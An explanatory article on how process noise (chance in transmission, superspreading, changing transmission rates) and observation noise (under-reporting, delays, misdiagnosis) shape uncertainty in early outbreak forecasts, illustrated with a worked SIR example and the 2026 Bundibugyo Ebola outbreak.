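# Process noise and observation noise in early outbreak forecasts

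## What an early outbreak forecast estimates, and from what data

An early outbreak forecast estimates how fast an infectious disease is spreading and how many cases will follow. Epidemiologists make such forecasts in the first weeks or months of an epidemic, usually from a short series of case counts. They most often report the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the mean number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. If R0 is above 1, the disease can spread, and the higher R0 is, the more transmission a health authority has to prevent to stop the disease.

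The Ebola epidemic of 2026 prompted one such forecast. On 15 May, the health ministries of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola disease. Less than a month later, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, projected case numbers three months ahead for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They cautioned that the true R0 might be higher or lower than the values they had used, and that a more precise estimate would need good data on cases and deaths over time.

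Such data were scarce. On 13 June, when laboratories had confirmed 782 Ebola cases, the modelling group Epiforecasts estimated that R0 was between 1.29 and 3.06 and that the true number of infections was 3.0 to 10.2 times the reported number. Both ranges appear in the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026). To halt growth, control measures would have had to prevent 23% of transmission if R0 was 1.29 and 67% if it was 3.06. By late October the outbreak in Congo had passed 10,000 confirmed cases, according to ABC News' *Experts warn of wider spread as Ebola outbreak reaches plateau* (2026).

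Better counting would narrow such ranges, but only up to a point, because an epidemic happens once. If an early patient had met one fewer relative, the same virus with the same R0 would have produced a different series of counts. A forecaster has only the series that occurred, and must judge how much of its shape comes from the disease and how much from chance.

### From a growth rate to R0

Case counts show how fast an outbreak is growing, and they show R0 only indirectly. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, new infections rise roughly in proportion to e^(rt), where t is time in days and r is the growth rate per day. The doubling time is ln 2 / r. R0 has no time scale, and Ma, Dushoff and colleagues (2013) point out in *Estimating Initial Epidemic Growth Rates* that epidemics with the same R0 can take days or years. The generation interval, which is the time between a person's infection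 and the infections that person causes, links R0 to r.

Investigators could in principle calculate R0 directly from how long people stay infectious and how many others they infect. Early in an outbreak they seldom have such detailed knowledge, as *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* notes, so they usually estimate r first and convert it to R0.

The simplest conversion comes from the SIR model, which sorts a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. Each infectious person infects others at a transmission rate β per day and recovers at a constant rate, after T days on average. Over that time the person infects βT others, so R0 = βT. Meanwhile the number of infectious people grows at the rate of new infections minus the rate of recoveries, so r = β − 1/T. Put together, these give

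R0 = 1 + rT.

The running example uses a transmission rate of 0.4 per day and a mean infectious period of 5 days. Then R0 = 0.4 × 5 = 2, the growth rate is 0.4 − 1/5 = 0.2 per day, and cases double in about 3.5 days. This growth is fast but realistic. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) cites earlier work for a median growth rate of 0.20 per day across 45 American cities during the 1918 influenza pandemic.

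Many diseases, such as Ebola, have a latent period, when an infected person cannot yet pass on the infection. The SEIR model adds a group of exposed people for this stage. Ma and colleagues simulated an SEIR epidemic with the same transmission rate and infectious period as the running example, plus a mean latent period of 2 days. R0 is still 2, because each case still infects two others, but the growth rate drops to 0.12 per day and the doubling time rises to almost 6 days. A given growth rate r therefore implies a larger R0 if there is a latent period. For the SEIR model with mean latent period L, the formula is R0 = (1 + rL)(1 + rT).

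Wallinga and Lipsitch showed that these formulas are all cases of one relation. Let i(t) be the number of new infections per day at time t, and let g(a) be the probability density of a generation interval of a days. A person who caught the disease a days ago now causes R0 g(a) new infections per day on average. Adding up over everyone who caught it in the past gives

i(t) = R0 ∫ i(t − a) g(a) da.

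During exponential growth, i(t − a) equals i(t) e^(−ra). Substitute this, cancel i(t) from both sides, and what remains is

1/R0 = ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da.

The integral is the moment generating function of the generation interval, M(z) = ∫ e^(za) g(a) da, evaluated at z = −r, so R0 = 1/M(−r). In the SIR model, the generation interval has an exponential distribution with mean T. Then M(−r) = 1/(1 + rT), which gives the simple formula R0 = 1 + rT.

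The shape of the generation interval distribution matters as well as its mean. The table keeps the growth rate at 0.2 per day and the mean generation interval at 5 days, and varies only the spread of the intervals. The middle rows use the gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with the formula from *Inferring the reproduction number using the renewal equation in heterogeneous epidemics*.

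| Generation intervals, mean 5 days | Formula | R0 when r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (SIR model) | 1 + rT | 2.00 |
| Gamma, shape 2 (SEIR model, two stages of 2.5 days) | (1 + rT/2)² | 2.25 |
| Gamma, shape 4 | (1 + rT/4)⁴ | 2.44 |
| All exactly 5 days | e^(rT) | 2.72 |

The last row gives an upper bound on R0 for a given growth rate and mean interval. When intervals vary, early transmissions speed an epidemic up more than late ones slow it down, so a smaller R0 produces the same growth rate. For influenza, with r = 0.20 and a mean interval of 2.85 days, Wallinga and Lipsitch got an R0 of 1.57 from the SIR formula, 1.73 from a histogram of intervals in Japanese households, and an upper bound of 1.77.

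None of that spread comes from noise in the counts. Even if r were known exactly, R0 would still be uncertain, because the generation interval is also an estimate and is hard to get right. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, distinguish the intrinsic distribution, which belongs in the formula, from the intervals that contact tracers observe. In a growing epidemic, recent infections outnumber older ones, so tracers who work back from new patients to their infectors find too many short intervals. Using those intervals directly in the formula gives an R0 that is too low.

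### The hidden epidemic and the counts

The SIR and SEIR models each have a deterministic and a stochastic version. In the deterministic version, people move between the groups at fixed rates, so the same starting point always produces the same smooth curve. In the stochastic version, the rates determine the probability that people move. Ma and colleagues, for example, divided time into steps of a tenth of a day and drew the number of new infections in each step at random from a distribution whose mean was set by the rates.

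The deterministic and stochastic versions give almost the same curve when a million people are infectious, but not when only one is. In the running example, a lone infectious person infects others at a rate of 0.4 per day and recovers at a rate of 0.2 per day, so they have a one-in-three chance of recovering before infecting anybody. The deterministic curve rises from the first day regardless. This is why Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi (2026), in *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*, single out small populations and the early stages of an epidemic as where chance matters most.

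Forecasters see reported cases rather than the infections themselves. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, included both in a model of the West African Ebola epidemic. Their model combines a hidden stochastic SEIR epidemic, in which H people become infectious each week, with a reporting process that turns H into a published count. The count is a random number with mean ρH, where the reporting probability ρ is the chance that an infection appears in the case counts.

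Process noise is randomness in the epidemic itself. It changes the number of infections, so its effects carry forward in time. Observation noise is randomness and error in the reported counts, which doesn't change the epidemic. Suppose the running example has, by chance, one extra infectious person today. That leads, on average, to four extra a week from now and sixteen a week later. If a clerk instead enters one case twice, today's count is one too high, but later infections are unaffected.

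The two-layer model leaves out the effect of detection on transmission. Health workers isolate the patients they find, so a case they miss may infect more people than one they count. But the model makes it easy to see that if ρ is constant, even if it is low, reported cases grow at the same rate as infections, so an analyst can estimate r without knowing how many cases are missing.

A forecast also depends on whether the analyst uses incidence, the number of new cases in each period, or a cumulative count, the running total of all cases so far. Health ministries often publish the total, and analysts can estimate incidence by subtracting one total from the next. Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, extracted official Congolese totals for Bundibugyo virus disease of 1,406 confirmed cases by 30 June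 and 2,073 by 14 July, a difference of 667, or about 48 a day. They did not automatically treat such differences as new cases, because officials sometimes revised the totals as they cleaned and reclassified their records.

Growth rates from cumulative counts need the same care. The rise from 1,406 to 2,073 in 14 days gives a growth rate of (ln 2,073 − ln 1,406)/14, or 0.028 per day, and a doubling time of 25 days. In steady exponential growth, the total and the incidence rise at the same rate, but the rates differ once growth slows. At a constant 48 cases a day, for example, a total of 2,073 still rises by more than 2% a day even though incidence is flat. Each total also contains every earlier case and every earlier error, so successive totals are not independent.

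### What the intervals mean

Most analysts estimate r or R0 from counts using the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts as a function of the parameter. Suppose an analyst knows how large the outbreak was two weeks ago. The expected number of reported cases today is 10 if the growth rate r is 0.2, and about 15 if it is 0.23. The actual count is 10. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual starting point for counts of separate events, a count of 10 has probability 0.125 when r = 0.2 and about 0.05 when r = 0.23, so the evidence favours 0.2 by a factor of about 2.5.

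For a series of counts, the analyst has to combine such probabilities, and how to do this depends on the type of noise. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, explains that observation errors at different times are plausibly independent, so without process noise the analyst can multiply the probabilities together. Process errors are not independent, because extra infections one week lead to more the next. When both types of noise are present, the analyst has to average over all the unobserved epidemics that could have produced the counts. King and colleagues did this with sequential Monte Carlo, which simulates many possible epidemics and gives more weight to those that match the data.

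A confidence interval contains the parameter values that the data do not rule out. The usual 95% interval includes every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. For the single count above, 0.23 easily meets this criterion. The rule is exact only for large samples, which a new outbreak does not provide. A credible interval, like the Epiforecasts range for R0, comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, perhaps from past Ebola outbreaks, updates it with the likelihood, and reports a range that contains 90% or 95% of the resulting probability.

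One can test either kind of interval by its coverage, the share of repeated trials in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Real epidemics can't be repeated, so researchers measure coverage on simulated ones, whose parameters are known. Ma simulated 400 SEIR epidemics, fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to each, and found that only 43% of the confidence intervals contained the true growth rate.

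The "true growth rate" here is the average rate at which the disease would grow over many epidemics. A single epidemic may grow faster or slower by chance. This variation is a problem for someone who wants to estimate R0, because a very precise interval for last month's growth can still miss R0. As Ma and colleagues observe, it is not a problem for someone who only wants to describe the epidemic at hand.

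All of this concerns parameter intervals, which are confidence or credible intervals for a fixed quantity such as R0. A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as next month's reported cases. It must account for uncertainty about R0 and for chance variation in both the epidemic and the case counts until then. That variation keeps a prediction interval from shrinking towards a point, as a parameter interval does with enough data.

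Even a small uncertainty in R0 can make a forecast very uncertain. Suppose that an analyst of the running example has narrowed the growth rate to between 0.18 and 0.22 per day, and knows that the SIR formula holds. R0 then lies between 1.9 and 2.1, which most people would call a precise estimate. But if nothing slows the epidemic, 100 infectious people become about 15,000 after 28 days at the lower growth rate and about 47,000 at the higher one. This range doesn't yet include the effects of chance in transmission or errors in the counts.

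## Process noise, or chance in transmission

Even if an analyst knew the transmission rate, the recovery rate and today's number of infectious people exactly, process noise would make next month's number uncertain.

Formally, let Xₙ be the state of the epidemic in week n, meaning the numbers of susceptible, infectious and recovered people. *Modeling and Inference for Infectious Disease Dynamics* (Bretó, 2018) describes transmission by the probability distribution of Xₙ given Xₙ₋₁. Process noise is the spread of that distribution for given parameters. If the transmission rate itself varies at random, the state also includes its current value.

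Process noise takes two forms. Demographic stochasticity arises because infections and recoveries are separate chance events. For example, one patient infects a nurse, while another recovers without meeting anyone. Environmental stochasticity comes from random changes in the transmission rate that affect everyone at once, as when a fuel shortage keeps a whole city at home. In a large outbreak, individual chance events mostly cancel out, but a change that affects everyone does not. According to Bretó, this is why demographic stochasticity matters most in small populations and environmental stochasticity overtakes it in large ones.

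### How far chance can move an outbreak

Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so each infectious person infects others at the same rate β, independently of other infectious people. Each recovers at rate γ = 1/T, which is 0.2 per day in the running example. This is a linear birth–death process, with infections as births and recoveries as deaths.

Let I be the number of infectious people, starting from I0. In a very short time dt, I rises by one with probability βI dt and falls by one with probability γI dt. The average change is (β − γ)I dt, so the mean grows exponentially at the rate r = β − γ:

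m(t) = I0 e^(rt).

Infections and recoveries push I in opposite directions, but both add to its variability, so the variance of the change is (β + γ)I dt. The variance V of the number infectious therefore obeys

dV/dt = 2rV + (β + γ)m.

The term 2rV is there because growth multiplies any differences that already exist between one possible epidemic and another. The term (β + γ)m comes from new chance events. The solution, which Davison, Hautphenne and Kraus (2018), in *Parameter estimation for discretely-observed linear birth-and-death processes*, also give, is

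V(t) = I0 × (β + γ)/(β − γ) × e^(rt)(e^(rt) − 1).

Dividing by the square of the mean gives the squared relative error:

V/m² = (β + γ)/(β − γ) × (1 − e^(−rt))/I0.

In the running example, (β + γ)/(β − γ) is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the squared relative error tends to 3/I0 as time passes. The table shows the results after 28 days, with the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean in the last column.

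| Infectious at the start | Mean after 28 days | Standard deviation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 467 | 173% |
| 50 | 13,500 | 3,300 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 270,000 | 14,800 | 5.5% |

A thousand infectious people act like a thousand separate one-person outbreaks, so good and bad luck largely offset each other. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of I0, the initial number of infectious people, so halving the error takes four times as many people.

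The relative error also depends on R0, because (β + γ)/(β − γ) equals (R0 + 1)/(R0 − 1). Chance matters more when R0 is lower. In this simple model, an outbreak that starts with 50 infectious people has an eventual relative error of 40% if R0 is 1.29, the low end of Epiforecasts' range for the 2026 Ebola epidemic, and 20% if R0 is 3.06, the high end.

### Why early luck lasts

Most of the relative error builds up in the first few days. In the running example, the factor 1 − e^(−rt) reaches one half after one doubling time (3.5 days) and three quarters after two. More chance events occur later, but each changes the epidemic by a smaller proportion because the epidemic is larger. Growth multiplies the early case numbers, so if one of two outbreaks has twice as many infectious people after the first week, it will on average still have twice as many a month later.

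Early luck therefore works like a head start or a delay. Morris, Maclean and Black (2024), in *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, write the number infectious, once exponential growth has set in, as

I(t) ≈ W e^(rt) = e^(r(t + ln W/r)).

Here W is a random number that depends almost entirely on the first few generations of infection. Two outbreaks with the same R0 but different values of W follow the same curve at different times. On a logarithmic scale their curves are parallel lines, and an outbreak with twice the W of another stays 3.5 days ahead of it.

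Morris and colleagues simulated SIR epidemics that began with one infectious person in a population of a million. The deterministic curve had the right growth rate and the right shape around the peak, but it could not reproduce the variation in peak timing. Epidemics that started slowly also peaked late. The time-shift approximation was less accurate in small populations. For an SEIR model, it differed clearly from the simulations in a population of 1,000 but only slightly in one of 10,000.

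The shifts can be large when an outbreak starts with few cases. In the running example, 90% of outbreaks that start with one case and survive are between 11 days behind the deterministic curve and 9 days ahead of it. With 50 people infectious at the start, the standard deviation of the shift is about 1.2 days, and with 1,000 it is less than 7 hours.

The number of people infectious today already includes the effects of chance in earlier transmission, so a forecaster who knows that number can use it as the new I0 without accounting for them separately. Those effects matter more when the forecaster estimates r, because they may have made the first few counts rise unusually quickly or slowly.

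### Extinction, and the outbreaks that take off

With only one infectious person, the commonest piece of luck is that the outbreak dies out. Let q be the probability that this eventually happens. In the running example, the first person recovers before infecting anybody with probability 1/3. Otherwise there are two infectious people, and both of their chains of infection have to die out, which has probability q². So

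q = 1/3 + (2/3)q².

The solutions are 1 and 1/2. When R0 is above 1, the extinction probability is the smaller solution, which is 1/2 here. For general rates, the smaller solution is γ/β, or 1/R0, a result that *Emergence failure of early epidemics* credits to Kendall. When R0 is 1 or less, extinction is certain.

When an outbreak goes extinct, it usually does so quickly. Davison and colleagues also give the probability of extinction by any given time. In the running example, it is 43% after one week and 48% after two, and it eventually reaches 50%. If ten people are infectious, each has an independent 1/2 chance of failing to start a lasting outbreak, so the probability that all ten fail is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

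*The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza* treats an epidemic's growth as essentially predictable once there are 20 concurrent cases, and calls that threshold conservatively high. It is high enough to make survival nearly certain, since with R0 = 2 only about one outbreak in a million would die out after reaching 20 concurrent cases. But the eventual size is less predictable, because starting from 20 infectious people gives a relative error of √(3/20), or 39%.

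Forecasters seldom study outbreaks that died out after two or three cases, and leaving these out changes both the mean and the relative error. In the running example, half of the outbreaks that start from one case have nobody infectious after 28 days, so the other half average about 540 infectious people, twice the overall mean of 270. Their relative error is about 100% instead of 173%, because the zeros are excluded.

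Selection also makes early growth look faster. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021) show in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* that outbreaks that take off tend to be those that grew unusually fast at first, and warn that a deterministic model fitted to such data can overestimate R0. In the running example, outbreaks that eventually take off average 7.9 infectious people after a week, compared with 4.1 for all outbreaks. The higher average implies a growth rate of 0.29 per day, which the formula R0 = 1 + rT converts to an R0 of 2.5 instead of 2. During the second week, their average grows at 0.204 per day, so most of the bias comes from the first week of data. The bias is negligible for an outbreak that already has 50 infectious people when the data begin.

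### Superspreading

Some people infect many others and most infect few or none. To describe this, epidemiologists use the offspring distribution, which gives the probability that one case infects 0, 1, 2 or more people. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005), gave each person their own expected number of infections, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean R0 and shape k. The actual number varies around that expectation as a Poisson count. The result is a negative binomial distribution, with variance

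R0 + R0²/k.

The offspring dispersion k measures how evenly cases infect others. When k is very large, everyone is expected to infect the same number of people, and the number each person actually infects follows a Poisson distribution. A small k means a few people cause most infections. The running example already has k = 1, because some people happen to stay infectious for longer than others.

The extinction probability for one case is now the smallest solution of q = (1 + R0(1 − q)/k)^(−k). If the epidemic is counted by generation instead of by day, the squared relative error in its size tends to (1 + R0/k)/((R0 − 1)I0), which is again 3/I0 when R0 = 2 and k = 1. R0 is 2 throughout the table.

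| Offspring distribution | Variance | Extinction from one case | Eventual relative error from 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 2 | 20% | 14% |
| k = 1 (running example) | 6 | 50% | 24% |
| k = 0.5 | 10 | 64% | 32% |
| k = 0.1 | 42 | 89% | 65% |

With k = 0.1, about 74% of cases infect nobody, so most introductions of the disease die out. Because the mean stays the same, the few outbreaks that survive are about nine times larger than average in this example. Superspreading leaves R0 unchanged but makes an outbreak's size much harder to predict from R0.

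Kenya's first imported case in the 2026 Ebola epidemic shows how much the probability of a large cluster depends on k. Kenya reported the case on 6 October, and by 20 October eight of that person's contacts had the disease, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Suppose the first patient infected all eight directly and R0 was 2. One person would infect at least eight others about once in 900 cases under a Poisson distribution, once in 26 with k = 1 and once in 13 with k = 0.1. A single cluster is poor evidence about k, though, because large clusters are more likely to attract attention than travellers who infect nobody.

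Even with good contact tracing, k is hard to measure. Many recorded chains of infection end in people with no known onward infections. Some of them infected nobody, and others infected people tracers never found. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* gives a median k of 0.87 for SARS when these terminal cases are left out. Across the diseases in the database, estimates are about ten times lower when the terminal cases are included. For a disease with R0 = 2, the probability that an outbreak starting from one case dies out is 53% if k is 0.87 and 89% if k is 0.1.

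The negative binomial is an assumption. Most of the COVID-19 studies reviewed in *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* used it, but one compared it with other distributions and warned that the wrong choice can distort the mean and variance when transmission is very uneven.

### Random changes in the transmission rate

By 20 October, WHO had counted 9,704 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In an outbreak of that size, demographic stochasticity alone would make forecasts for the next few weeks only slightly uncertain. Forecasts remain uncertain partly because the transmission rate can change across the whole population.

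A common way to represent such changes is a random walk in the logarithm of the transmission rate:

d ln βₜ = σ dBₜ,

where Bₜ is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Each day ln β moves up or down by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.02, a typical daily change is about 2%. The logarithm keeps the transmission rate positive. Because each day starts from the previous day's value, changes persist, as *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* explains for its Ebola model. The standard deviation of ln β after t days is σ√t, so with σ = 0.02 the rate typically wanders about 11% from its starting value in 28 days.

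To see what this does to the epidemic, leave out demographic stochasticity. The number infectious then grows at the rate βₜ − γ, and

ln I(t) = ln I0 + ∫ (βₛ − γ) ds, with the integral running from 0 to t.

I0 appears only in the first term, so it scales every possible epidemic by the same factor and doesn't affect their relative spread. An outbreak with 50,000 infectious people has the same relative uncertainty from this source as one with 50. In Bretó's formulation, demographic stochasticity produces a variance proportional to I over a short time, while environmental stochasticity produces one proportional to I². Dividing by I² gives a relative variance that shrinks as 1/I in the demographic case and stays constant in the environmental one.

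For small σ, the standard deviation of ln I(t) is roughly βσ√(t³/3), with β at its starting value. In the running example with σ = 0.02, this is about 9% after one week and 24% after two. After four weeks it is 0.68, so an epidemic one standard deviation above the median is about twice the median size. Demographic stochasticity adds only 5.5% for an outbreak that starts with 1,000 infectious people.

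Each new week of data helps to estimate a transmission rate, β, that is unknown but constant. If β changes randomly over time, old data gradually become less useful, and even perfect knowledge of today's rate leaves next month's uncertain. Bretó makes the related point that a parameter drawn at random once and then held constant creates differences between epidemics, but no extra variability within any one of them.

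The random walk is convenient, but its variance grows in proportion to time without limit, so a long enough forecast will include transmission rates that no real population could produce. *Capturing the time-varying drivers of an epidemic using stochastic dynamical systems* (2012) recommends the random walk when researchers have no prior information or want to impose few restrictions. If they expect the contact rate to settle down, the paper suggests an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which pulls the rate back towards a long-run mean. Over a few weeks the two processes can behave similarly, and a short series of counts may not show which is better.

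Environmental stochasticity can also stop outbreaks. In *Nonlinear effects of noise on outbreaks of mosquito-borne diseases*, Dahlin, Ebey and colleagues (2026) simulated a disease whose spread depends on randomly varying mosquito traits, running each setting 100,000 times. When R0 was above 1, stronger environmental noise made an outbreak of more than 100 cases less likely, even without demographic stochasticity. The largest outbreaks occurred at intermediate noise levels. One way noise can suppress an outbreak is through the compounding of good and bad periods. If cases double one week and fall by 60% the next, the average weekly change is a rise of 20%, but the outbreak ends up 20% smaller. The exact results depend on mosquito biology and would not apply directly to Ebola.

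### Funerals and changes in behaviour

Real events do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. Suppose ten mourners catch Ebola at a funeral. The cluster is process noise rather than observation noise, because ten more people are infected and may infect others. It increases the number of infectious people by 50% if there were 20 beforehand, but by only 1% if there were 1,000. A model with a small k allows for occasional clusters like this, so a single one is ordinary demographic stochasticity.

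If funerals keep producing clusters, deaths predict new infections, and a model without funerals omits a cause of transmission that an analyst could include. Adding a noise term may still let the model match past counts, but the model cannot estimate how many infections safe burials would prevent. The same cluster can therefore be noise in one model and a predictable result in another. To choose between these treatments, an analyst can check whether information available at the time would have improved the forecast.

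Early in an epidemic, forecasters often lack that information. In *Modelling process uncertainty*, Funk (2023) contrasts what forecasters knew about Ebola, such as an average incubation period of about nine days, with a longer list of unknowns, including funeral transmission, spatial spread, interventions, and changes in behaviour and reporting. Funk lets R0 follow a random walk on a logarithmic scale. This reflects the uncertainty better than holding R0 constant, but changes in reporting need separate treatment. If a laboratory clears a backlog and the model assumes constant reporting, the random walk may wrongly raise R0 to fit the extra cases and carry that error into the forecast.

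Some events also affect more than one person but not everyone. A rumour, for example, might keep the residents of one village away from its clinic. If similar shocks strike ten equally affected villages independently, they partly cancel out, and their combined relative effect is about a third of the effect on one village. This reduction depends on the number of villages, not the number of cases in each. A model that treats all 1,000 patients as independent would understate the uncertainty, while one that applies every shock to the whole country would overstate it.

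Changes in behaviour are harder to classify, because they are partly predictable. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, a study of forecasts for the Western Area of Sierra Leone in 2014–15, used a random walk to capture behavioural changes and interventions that the forecasters did not know about at the time. The random walk makes a rise and a fall in ln β equally likely, but people who see neighbours die of Ebola may avoid visitors and stop touching the sick, so a fall is often more likely. The random walk can follow that decline in past data, but in its forecasts the rate starts at the latest estimate and is no more likely to fall than to rise.

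Forecasters can include the expected direction of change in the model and treat only the remaining uncertainty as noise. For example, if a health ministry announces that safe burial teams will start work on Monday, they can include that date and a likely reduction in transmission. They still don't know how many families will call the teams, so that uncertainty is left as noise.

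## Observation noise, and how its share changes as an outbreak grows

A person with Ebola enters the official count only if they seek care, a health worker suspects the disease, a laboratory finds the virus and a clerk records the result. Any of these steps can fail, and they fail more often in some weeks than in others, which creates observation noise in the count.

*Estimating Unobservable States in Stochastic Epidemic Models with Partial Information* (Ouabo Kamkumo, Mbouandi Njiasse and Wunderlich, 2025) lists more reasons why recorded cases differed from actual infections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many infected people had no symptoms, some regions had few tests, screening criteria varied, and some people avoided testing because they feared isolation. The paper separates uncertainty about how many people are infected today ("nowcast" uncertainty) from uncertainty about unpredictable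 events still to come (forecast uncertainty).

### How many infections reach the count

Suppose H people become infectious in a week and each is counted independently with probability ρ. The count is then binomial, with mean ρH and variance ρ(1 − ρ)H. Colaneri, Damian and Frey (2025), in *A filtering approach for statistical inference in a stochastic SIR model*, use a binomial count for COVID-19 in Austria, with a detection probability that reflects the availability and reliability of tests. Their model draws each day's count from everyone who is infectious, not only new cases.

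If ρ is small, the binomial is close to a Poisson distribution, whose variance is ρH. Many analysts use the Poisson for any value of ρ. This exaggerates the noise when most infections are reported, because a Poisson count still varies even when ρ is 1 and every infection is reported.

Both distributions assume that the health system finds or misses each case independently. But if a clinic loses a week's forms, all its cases disappear together. To allow for this, multiply ρ each week by a random factor with mean 1 and variance κ. The count now varies for two reasons. For a given reporting probability it has the Poisson variance, which averages ρH, and changes in the reporting probability add κ(ρH)². With expected count μ = ρH, the total is

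variance = μ + κμ².

If the random factor has a gamma distribution, the count has a negative binomial distribution. The offspring distribution used to model superspreading has the same form, but its variation increases as k gets smaller, while the count's variation increases as κ gets larger. The table shows the standard deviation of the count as a percentage of its mean.

| Expected count | Poisson (κ = 0) | κ = 0.05 |
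|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 39% |
| 100 | 10% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 22% |

With κ = 0.05, the relative error never falls below √κ, or 22%, however many cases there are. When a strike closes a tenth of the laboratories, the count falls by about a tenth, whether it would have been 100 or 10,000.

From weekly Ebola reports up to 1 October 2014, King and colleagues estimated κ at 0.37 for Guinea, 0.24 for Liberia and 0.038 for Sierra Leone. These values correspond to typical weekly errors of 61%, 49% and 19% when counts are large. The estimates are imprecise (Guinea's 95% interval is 0.22 to 0.62) and may reflect more than reporting errors, because a fitted κ also includes any week-to-week scatter not accounted for by the rest of the model.

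### Delays and mistaken diagnoses

*Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* (Parag, Lambert and colleagues) identifies under-reporting and delays as the main sources of noise in surveillance data. Under-reporting leaves some cases out of the counts permanently, while delays make the most recent days look better than they were because some of their cases have not been counted yet.

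Suppose that in the running example the time from first symptoms to report has an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 days. If a health ministry plots cases by the date symptoms began, the plot includes only 18% of the reportable cases that began yesterday, 75% of those from a week ago and 94% of those from two weeks ago. The missing recent cases, combined with the epidemic's growth, produce a curve that peaks 3.5 days before the present and then falls, although the true number of new cases per day has doubled over those 3.5 days. Similarly, in Ontario on 1 April 2020, the COVID-19 curve by reporting date was accelerating while the curve by approximate date of first symptoms was falling fast.

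Counts by reporting date avoid this false decline. They lag behind infections, but grow at the same rate if the distribution of delays stays the same. In the example, the number of cases reported each day is half the number of reportable cases that begin that day.

Changing delays are more harmful than constant ones. If laboratories fall behind and the delay rises from 4 days to 8 over four weeks, 28 days of cases are reported over 32 days. The apparent growth rate drops from 0.2 to 0.175 per day, and the formula R0 = 1 + rT gives 1.88 instead of 2. Backlogs also make the errors in neighbouring weeks correlated. If a laboratory holds 40 results over a weekend, one week's count is 40 too low and the next is 40 too high.

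Misdiagnosis can remove cases or add them. Missed infections lower ρ, but the number of false cases depends on how many people have other illnesses. Ebola and malaria both begin with fever. Suppose health workers wrongly record 20 malaria patients as Ebola cases every week. If there are 10 true reported cases in the first week of the running example, the first four weekly totals are 30, 61, 184 and 687. The growth rate between successive weeks appears to be 0.10, 0.16 and 0.19 per day. The error shrinks as true cases come to outnumber false ones, but an analyst with only the first two weeks of data would estimate an R0 of 1.5.

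### When the reporting probability changes

More data of the same kind reduce noise, which scatters estimates around the right value, but not bias, which pushes them in one direction. A low but constant ρ does not bias the estimated growth rate.

A changing ρ does bias the estimated growth rate. Suppose new laboratories open and ρ doubles over 28 days at a steady exponential rate. This adds ln 2/28, or about 0.025 per day, to the growth rate of reported cases. In the running example, the apparent growth rate rises from 0.2 to 0.225 per day and the estimate of R0 from 2 to about 2.12. If ρ halves over the same period, the estimate of R0 falls to 1.88.

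An error of 0.12 in R0 matters more when an epidemic is barely growing, though it may seem small beside the other uncertainties in R0. If infections are steady but the share of them that is reported doubles in 28 days, reported cases double too, and officials may conclude that their control measures have failed. The opposite error can occur when testing reaches its limit. If laboratories can confirm only 50 cases a day, the count levels off at 50 while infections keep doubling every 3.5 days.

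A longer series doesn't remove this kind of bias. If ρ keeps rising at the same rate, another month of data gives a narrower interval around 2.12, which is then less likely to include the true value of 2.

Better detection can also slow transmission. In a second version of their model, Colaneri and colleagues quarantine everyone who tests positive. If each infectious person has a probability q of detection per day, the reproduction number early in an epidemic is β/(γ + q − γq), with β and γ as daily values. With the running example's values and q = 0.1, R falls from 2 to 1.43. A testing campaign may therefore raise counts at first and slow their growth later, and an analyst who treats it only as a change in ρ will miss the second effect.

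### How the balance shifts as an outbreak grows

Taylor, Dushoff and Weitz (2018), in *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R0 of Ebola*, suggest that observation noise accounts for a larger share of the uncertainty relative to process noise as the number of infected people rises. They do not derive this but cite Ma and colleagues, who make the narrower point that sampling affects incidence more than demographic stochasticity does if the population is large and the disease is rarely reported.

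The running example can test the broader claim. Suppose a forecaster knows that I0 people are infectious today and wants to predict how many cases will be reported over the next seven days. The expected number of infections in that week is

H = ∫ 0.4 × I0 e^(0.2t) dt, from 0 to 7, or about 6.1 × I0.

For process noise, the formula for a birth–death process gives a squared relative error of

3(1 − e^(−7r))/I0 ≈ 2.26/I0.

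For observation noise, dividing the variance of the count by the square of its mean gives

(ρH + κρ²H²)/(ρH)² = 1/(ρH) + κ.

Process noise and observation noise are independent, so their squared errors add. The share of process noise is its squared error divided by the total. The table uses ρ = 0.5 and κ = 0.05.

| Infectious at the start | Process noise | Observation noise | Share of process noise |
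|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.226 | 0.083 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.053 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 4% |

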